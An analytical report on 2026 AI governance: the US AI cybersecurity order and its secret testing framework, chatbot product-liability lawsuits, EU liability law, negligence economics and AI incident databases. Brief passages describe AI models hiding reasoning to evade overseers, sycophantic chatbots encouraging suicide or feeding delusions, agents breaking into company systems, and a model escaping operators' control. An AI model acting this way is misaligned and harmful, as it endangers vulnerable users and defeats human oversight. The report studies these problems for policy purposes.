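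Governments can still evaluate AI models for risks that don't involve an attacker. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. It draws on the ways real users ask the question, in five languages and in both speech and text. A security mandate makes an institute less likely to decide that misleading ordinary users is worth testing for, but does not rule it out.

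### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that moved American testing further towards the intelligence agencies. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold. The test for those capabilities is classified. The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models pass the threshold after consulting other officials.

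A model's size, compute, number of users and skill in biology do not matter under this definition. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not count as a "covered frontier model", although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
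- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the draft had allowed 90 days before public release, and that the White House shortened the period after companies objected that it would slow them down. The two periods may not be directly comparable, because the signed text counts back from the release to trusted partners. That release could come weeks before the public one, so the government may get access more than 30 days before the public does.

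Three departments had to design the test and the framework: the Treasury, Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the NSA. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, was only one of the parties they had to consult. The order does not mention CAISI, the government's existing specialist in testing AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the choice of the NSA significant.

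The order does not let any of these agencies block a release. It expressly denies authority for a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance, and it sets no penalty for a developer who declines to take part. The government still had other ways to restrict a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" that stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the week after the order. Companies therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers, even though they were free to refuse a review.

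The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. This is almost purely a security frame, and one section instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches, and tells officials to help rural hospitals and local utilities improve their defences. The public-health official in the hospital example would have started with measures like these.

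The president's order specified cyber capability as the thing to measure and chose the NSA in the same document, which suggests that the focus on hacking did not originate with the agency. Officials were probably responding to real advances in models' ability to attack computer networks, as well as to the national security frame. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the government completed the framework only weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. An administration with a different frame might also have worried about hacking, but it would have had less reason to keep its threshold secret.

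### The framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August an official told CBS News that the White House framework for testing AI models was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

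By then, groups on both the left and the right were asking the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The secrecy was meant to keep information from hostile states, but it also kept American start-ups from learning rules that the large companies already knew.

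Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued at the start of September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but the AI critic Gary Marcus judged that they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

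The group then narrowed its request to the text of the framework and a few related matters, including the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records, which includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

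The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page document, which broadly cover classified information, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal discussions. The third fits a finished policy poorly, especially one that officials had already met with companies to discuss.

The public also lost an existing source of information. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tested while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported instruction (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The order does not require the pause, and it allows agencies to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

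### Secrecy, scope and survival

The usual defence of secrecy is that the tests depend on sensitive information. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon is partly a guide to making one, and companies could train their models to pass a published test. It is a much weaker reason to hide how a company enters the scheme, how long a review takes or who counts as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and outsiders currently cannot verify even the rules of the American review.

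Britain's institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and with defence scientists, and has had "security" in its name since 2025. It still published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with findings from tests of more than 30 systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology, and it releases some of its testing software. A security frame can therefore coexist with a fair amount of openness, which may depend more on which agency leads. The British institute consults intelligence officials but is run as a research body, whereas the American order put an intelligence agency in charge of the central judgement.

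Defenders of the renamings also argue that security is politically durable. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie published a statement in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited bipartisan support for the survival of the US institute's "core mission". The institute, which the previous president had created, might well have closed under Trump if it had kept its old name and mandate. Nobody can check this, but there is some reason for doubt, because the British institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 with "safety" still in its name. The American centre also survived with more companies to test, but within a year of the renaming it had lost the lead on the government's most important test and, at least for a time, permission to publish.

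The complaint about scope is partly right. When the name changed, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI. Research on models' own conduct has continued, though some critics of the new name expected it to suffer. The British institute still describes its subject as "AI safety and security" and funds work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews to examine whether people will still be able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate them after an incident.

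The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that how far people can trust AI systems with long, autonomous tasks will depend on the quality of this oversight. The report also looks at how today's methods could stop working as models improve. For example, if overseers relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, they would lose that check if a later model could solve the same problems without writing anything down.

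This is strong evidence that a security institute can study risks beyond those from criminals and hostile states. It is also evidence that such an institute can make its concerns public. But a study based largely on interviews and existing literature is better at describing a problem than measuring it, and it cannot show how often a model would try to evade its overseers.

Research on loss of control may have survived partly because it is easy to describe as a security problem. A model that hides its reasoning and evades safeguards resembles an intruder, so security officials can see why someone should study it. Bias is harder to describe that way, since a model can rank one group's job applications below another's without any person or model trying to breach a system.

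## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: AI as a defective product

Government testers try to find out what a model could do before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt, to decide who should pay. Since October 2024, American families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and a killing, and in 2026 state governments began suing too. Courts now face the question of whether an AI system is a product, which people usually answer with metaphors.

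### What a claimant has to prove

Under American product-liability law, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective, that the defect caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In chatbot cases, the alleged defect is either a dangerous design or a missing warning.

Most claimants sue for both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company is liable for a defect in its product even if it was careful. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable company would have done more. Suppose a company tests its chatbot in conversations of up to 50 messages and finds that it always directs suicidal users to a crisis line, but in untested conversations of 500 messages it sometimes stops doing so. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that a reasonable company would have tested longer conversations. For strict liability, she only has to show that the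 chatbot was unsafe in ordinary use.

Strict liability and negligence differ less in practice, because courts often judge whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking what a careful maker would have done. Lawyers still plead both, as in Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), which claims design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

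Causation is usually harder to prove than the defect. Many people who die by suicide were already ill or unhappy, and the company will point this out. The chatbot does not have to be the only cause, but the claimant has to connect the death to the particular defect, not just to the person's use of the chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Over the following months he spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

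His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which had just paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character Technologies' model. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, and that product law didn't cover the app because it was a service.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the plaintiff's claims go ahead. American courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, and earlier judges had rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial court had accepted that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where the plaintiff said its design had distracted a driver. The judge in *Garcia* likewise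 treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of any way to exclude indecent content, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

This line is hard to draw for a chatbot. An age check is plainly part of the app, but when a character insists that it is a real person, that is both a design choice by the company and a sentence the user reads. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Read broadly, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design.

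The judge ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged negligence, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its app and could control that risk. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

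The ruling decided only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. He also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

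This case will not answer that question, because the defendants agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it and several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The terms were not available when ABC 17 News reported on the settlement, which also ended four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Some of the opioid settlements forced companies to publish internal documents, but the main public result here is one trial judge's order, which other courts do not have to follow.

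Three suits in another Florida court accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of contributing to a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI answered that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product". If courts agree that ChatGPT is not a product, claimants can't use strict liability and will have to rely on negligence and consumer law.

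### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective. The same day, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, an admission that might complicate its defense.

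In its formal answer in November, OpenAI said the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, according to Kang (2025) in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* adds that the company cited earlier risk factors in his life and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them.

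Misuse is a weak defence if the maker could have foreseen it, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will be suicidal teenagers. The 100 warnings could help either side, because they suggest both that the boy had plenty of notice and that the system repeatedly detected the danger but kept the conversation going. Section 230 concerns content from other users, but ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. Courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

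More suits followed, and on 3 February 2026 a judge put twelve of them, including *Raine*, into a single proceeding, No. 5431. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), keeps the claims separate but gives one judge control of the preliminary stages, so that the lawyers do not argue over the same company documents twelve times. OpenAI supported the plan. Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did a bank suing over the death of a woman whose son had killed her. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge was in place, so the Raines had to wait for the other plaintiffs, most of whom had sued months after them.

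Of the eight cases in the original request, five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege the same design defects in each:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details between conversations;
- a manner that imitates human empathy;
- sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and mirroring their feelings;
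- a tendency to prolong conversations.

Millions of users want a chatbot that remembers them and is kind, so a court that weighs risk against benefit will have to decide how much of those qualities users should give up to protect the few who come to harm.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, expected three more suits to join the proceeding in October. One is about a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. If that is accurate, the company can't use its easiest argument about causation, which is that an existing mental illness caused the harm.

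Other judges have since ruled on smaller points. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of the man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge doubted that the related state case, which is mainly about the killing, would settle everything in the federal suit, which is mainly about the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). The same day a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT was feeding his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether a chatbot was defective or had caused a death.

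### The state suits of 2026

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. But Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes it as a consumer-protection suit with ten counts. The state also wants the court to declare ChatGPT and Altman a public nuisance (Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*), a legal theory that failed against opioid makers in Oklahoma.

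Much of the argument so far has been about where to hold the trial. By July the case was in federal court and Florida was trying to move it back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September the federal judge returned it there (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), who read the complaints for *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite, among other things, its statements to parents, its 12+ and 13+ age ratings, and a pledge of computing power for safety research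 that they say it did not keep. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and complain about autonomous agents that broke into other companies' systems.

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October under its deceptive-trade law and a children's online safety act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then running for the US Senate with heavy backing from Elon Musk, whose own chatbot competes with ChatGPT. Klibanoff notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that Texas has taken no action over Musk's chatbot, even though the chatbot has let users make pornographic fakes of real people, including children. The claims may still be sound, but concern about defective products is probably not the only reason Texas chose to sue OpenAI.

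| Suit | Main legal theory | What it targets | What the claimants want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits in California | Product liability and negligence | Design and missing warnings | Damages |
| Florida, 1 June | Consumer protection, public nuisance | A dangerous product and Altman's own role | Penalties; no ChatGPT for minors; outside guardrails on new models |
| Eight states, 14 October | Consumer protection | Claims that ChatGPT was safe; use of children's data | Penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT |
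| Texas, 23 October | Consumer protection, child online safety | Claims of safety and reliability; weak age checks | $10,000 per violation; no access for minors; outside approval of new models |

States can avoid the hardest parts of a product case by suing under consumer-protection law, which lets them win penalties by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The size of the penalties depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Texas wants $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). The total would be $2 billion if the court counted each of 200,000 teenage users as one violation, but $400,000 if it counted 40 misleading statements.

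A company can answer a deception claim by changing its wording without making its product safer. OpenAI could tell parents bluntly that ChatGPT may harm their children, stop advertising its safety, and leave the model as it is. That may be why the states ask for much more than honest advertising. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*), and Texas wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve every new model. Some of the eight states want to restrict self-improving models until the company can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states are using laws meant for misleading advertisements to ask local judges for the kind of pre-release approval that President Trump declined to authorise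 in his June order.

A settlement is more likely than a court order on that scale. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

### Safeguards that followed the lawsuits

Both companies have added protections since the first suits. Most of them match defects that the plaintiffs had listed.

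| Date | Company | Safeguard | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-up with a crisis line; reminder after an hour's use | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | Texas families sued the same week |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts to parents about acute distress | The Raines sued in August |
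| November 2025 | Character.AI | Age checks; no open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits; a federal inquiry; a new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Seven more suits in November |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Florida sued in June |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits prompted these changes, and for parental controls it is close to conclusive. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued, although it said the work was already under way. The later changes are harder to attribute to litigation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affected children, and parents testified in the Senate. California passed a law on such chatbots the next month. Character.AI mentioned regulators' questions and news reports when it announced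 its ban on open-ended chat for minors. The parents' testimony and much of the news coverage stemmed from the lawsuits, so litigation may have influenced companies more through publicity than through the threat of damages.

OpenAI had also changed its models without a lawsuit. In April 2025, it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints. Internal documents might show how much the company's lawyers influenced the later decisions, but *Garcia* settled before a trial could make such documents public.

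It is also unclear how well the safeguards work. According to Fortune, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October 2026 that some protections in the teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they did.

### Europe's new product law

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question American judges are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot already on the market by then stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it, which an update can do. Because models change every few months, most chatbots will probably come under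 the new rules soon.

Liability is strict and covers medically recognised harm to mental health. The larger change is in what the claimant has to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

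Suppose a user suffers a psychotic episode after four months of conversations with a chatbot. She has the conversations and a diagnosis, but she cannot show how the company changed the model during those months or what its tests found. She might have lost for that reason under the old EU directive. Under the new one, the company must hand over the test results or start the case at a disadvantage. An American claimant could already demand such documents, because pre-trial disclosure is much broader in the United States than in most of Europe, but a court would not presume anything in her favor just because the product is complex.

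The difficulty in *Garcia* also arises under the directive. Its recitals state that information is not a product and that the rules should not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. A company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, and European courts will have to distinguish the software from its answers. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination on its own. A separate proposal on AI liability would have helped people sue over faulty conduct, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

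### The negligence formula and losses too large to pay

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is due when

B < P × L,

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

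Suppose a chatbot company faces a 10% chance each year of a $50 million injury, and an age check would cut that chance to 4%. The check would prevent an expected 0.06 × $50 million = $3 million in harm a year. The company is therefore negligent if it could install the check for $2 million and does not, but not if the check would cost $4 million.

Hand's formula works as a deterrent only if the company can pay for the loss. Say a frontier model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a $2 billion precaution would halve the risk. The precaution is worth 0.0005 × $10 trillion = $5 billion to society, so by the formula the company should take it. But a company with $200 billion in assets can lose at most $200 billion, so halving the risk saves it only 0.0005 × $200 billion = $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would not spend $2 billion to save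 $100 million. It would be negligent, and its victims could sue for its remaining assets, provided the courts still functioned after the catastrophe.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller, related accident happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, without the proof of malice or recklessness that American law usually requires. Weil would also apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development and require developers to carry insurance.

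In the example, the company could never pay for $9.8 trillion of the catastrophe's damage. At a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, that is an expected loss of $9.8 billion a year. Suppose the company also has a 20% chance each year of a related $100 million accident, such as a model that escapes its operators' control and damages a few firms before it is stopped. To collect $9.8 billion a year on average, a court would have to award $49 billion in punitive damages for that accident ($9.8 billion ÷ 0.2). Halving the risk of catastrophe would halve the punitive damages and save the company $4.9 billion a year on average, so the $2 billion precaution would be worth buying.

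A punitive award of $49 billion on a $100 million injury is a ratio of 490 to 1. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. One precedent helps Weil's side. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court upheld a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. Legislatures could authorise such awards by statute, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

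A jury also probably could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the award would be $4.9 billion under the first estimate and $490 billion under the second, which is more than the company owns. Weil can fairly reply that regulators have to make the same guess when they decide how strict to be, and that a company's own engineers are better placed to make it than juries or regulators. The company would at least lose money if its guess was too optimistic.

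A more serious problem is that the scheme only works if a smaller accident happens first. With a 2% annual chance of one instead of 20%, the award would again have to be $490 billion. If the first accident is the catastrophe, the company never pays for the risk. Such large awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. Weil has argued that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, but for this kind of risk a licence or a mandatory test has the advantage of coming before the accident.

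### Harms without a claimant

Some harms are too small or too scattered for one person to sue over. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs 30 million people $5 each, the total is $150 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. A class action can combine such claims if they are similar enough. A mother is trying to do this in a suit she filed against OpenAI on 13 October 2026 over the collection of children's data. State attorneys general can also sue without an individual victim. Paxton's list of harms includes users who have "lost critical thinking skills", which no single user could easily prove or put a price on.

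Even a lawsuit over a grave injury can fail when the injury has many possible causes. Suppose that 1,000 people in a state would normally have a first psychotic episode in a year, and that heavy chatbot use causes another 100. If nothing distinguishes those 100 patients from the rest, the chance that a chatbot caused any one patient's illness is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so all 1,100 patients could sue and lose. Only someone who counted episodes across the whole state and knew how many to expect could detect the extra 100.

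## AI incident databases: counting harm as epidemiologists count disease

An epidemiologist could find those 100 extra psychotic episodes without knowing which patients a chatbot harmed. She would need a reliable count of episodes, an estimate of how many people use chatbots heavily, and a similar state or earlier year for comparison.

Treating a technology's risks as a public-health problem means asking how many people it harms, who they are, how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, and what makes harm rarer. The first tool is a case definition, which sets what counts as a case so that two hospitals count the same thing. Reporting duties require people who see cases to report them. Surveillance, in the medical sense, is the continuous collection and analysis of those reports. Harm reduction uses the results to make harm rarer. AI has early versions of all four, but companies report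 so little that most of the evidence comes from newspapers.

### How two databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that opened in 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he started work on it in 2018 because aviation and nuclear power learned from their recorded failures while AI companies kept repeating theirs. Volunteers send in material, mostly news articles, and editors decide what qualifies and group articles about the same event. By spring 2026 the archive held 1,460 incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, so a small group of contributors largely determines what it contains.

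The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. By spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

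The AI Incident Database and the OECD use different case definitions. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, and his wife stops him. The database accepts near harm, so its editors could record this as an incident. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and would call this a hazard.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a case must pass to enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to meet its definition of an incident. If half of all cases got through each stage, 1 in 64 would reach the database. In practice, some kinds of case are much more likely to get through than others. A shocking chatbot reply that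 spreads on social media will probably get in, while a credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not.

News reports can also inflate the numbers. The OECD's software gathers articles for four days after an event and often records later ones as separate incidents, so the same death can be counted again when the family sues months later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, 12 matches for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two entries about general patterns.

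The databases also influence the news. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian*, citing a "study", reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### The missing denominator

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a rise of 55%, but it does not show that AI became more dangerous, because the count depends on three things:

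recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

The table starts from a hypothetical 2024 with 100 million uses, in which the database recorded a tenth of all harms. The figures in each of the other rows produce exactly 362 incidents.

| Scenario | Uses (millions) | Share recorded | Total harms | Harms per million uses | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 10% | 2,330 | 23.3 | |
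| 2025, use doubles | 200 | 10% | 3,620 | 18.1 | down 22% |
| 2025, use rises by a fifth | 120 | 10% | 3,620 | 30.2 | up 29% |
| 2025, use doubles, press loses interest | 200 | 5% | 7,240 | 36.2 | up 55% |
| 2025, use doubles, press pays more attention | 200 | 20% | 1,810 | 9.1 | down 61% |

For chatbots, it is modest to assume that use doubled. ChatGPT alone grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. But the database also covers face recognition, driverless cars and many other systems, and nobody knows their total use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but news coverage is only a rough denominator because it reflects what journalists write about rather than what people use.

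Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply a denominator for chatbots and self-harm. They combined estimates of American chatbot use with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They calculated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They then estimated how many of these went badly, meaning that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. That number rose by about two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

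This is a good example of why rates matter, but the evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks. The share of conversations that went badly comes entirely from OpenAI's published scores for its own models. The calculation applies those scores to every other company's chatbots and extends them back to early 2024. If OpenAI graded its newer models too generously, the improvement is smaller than calculated. Mengesha and colleagues rated their confidence as medium. Allowing for rough margins of error, they estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10% chance that both were rising. In the remaining cases, the trend was too close to flat to classify.

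### Six phases, tested on driverless cars

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had poor case counts but still had to decide when to close schools. Many used broad phases, such as acceleration and decline, and tied a set of measures to each. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for any type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody looked.
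2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level, and precautions have made little difference.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but they are fewer for the amount of use and less severe.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work, and cases are few and minor.

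A type of incident can also move backwards through the phases if a safeguard stops working. In the first two phases a government might only monitor incidents, while in the third and fourth it would send investigators and consider audits or mandatory reporting.

To assign phases, the paper corrected incident counts for late reporting and, where possible, for the amount of use and media attention, then looked for rises, falls and sudden breaks. Driverless cars offered a rare chance to check the results, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months.

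The database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20. When the paper assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months.

To judge whether 15.3% is good, one has to know how often the sources would agree by luck. Two doctors who each call 90% of X-rays healthy, at random, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

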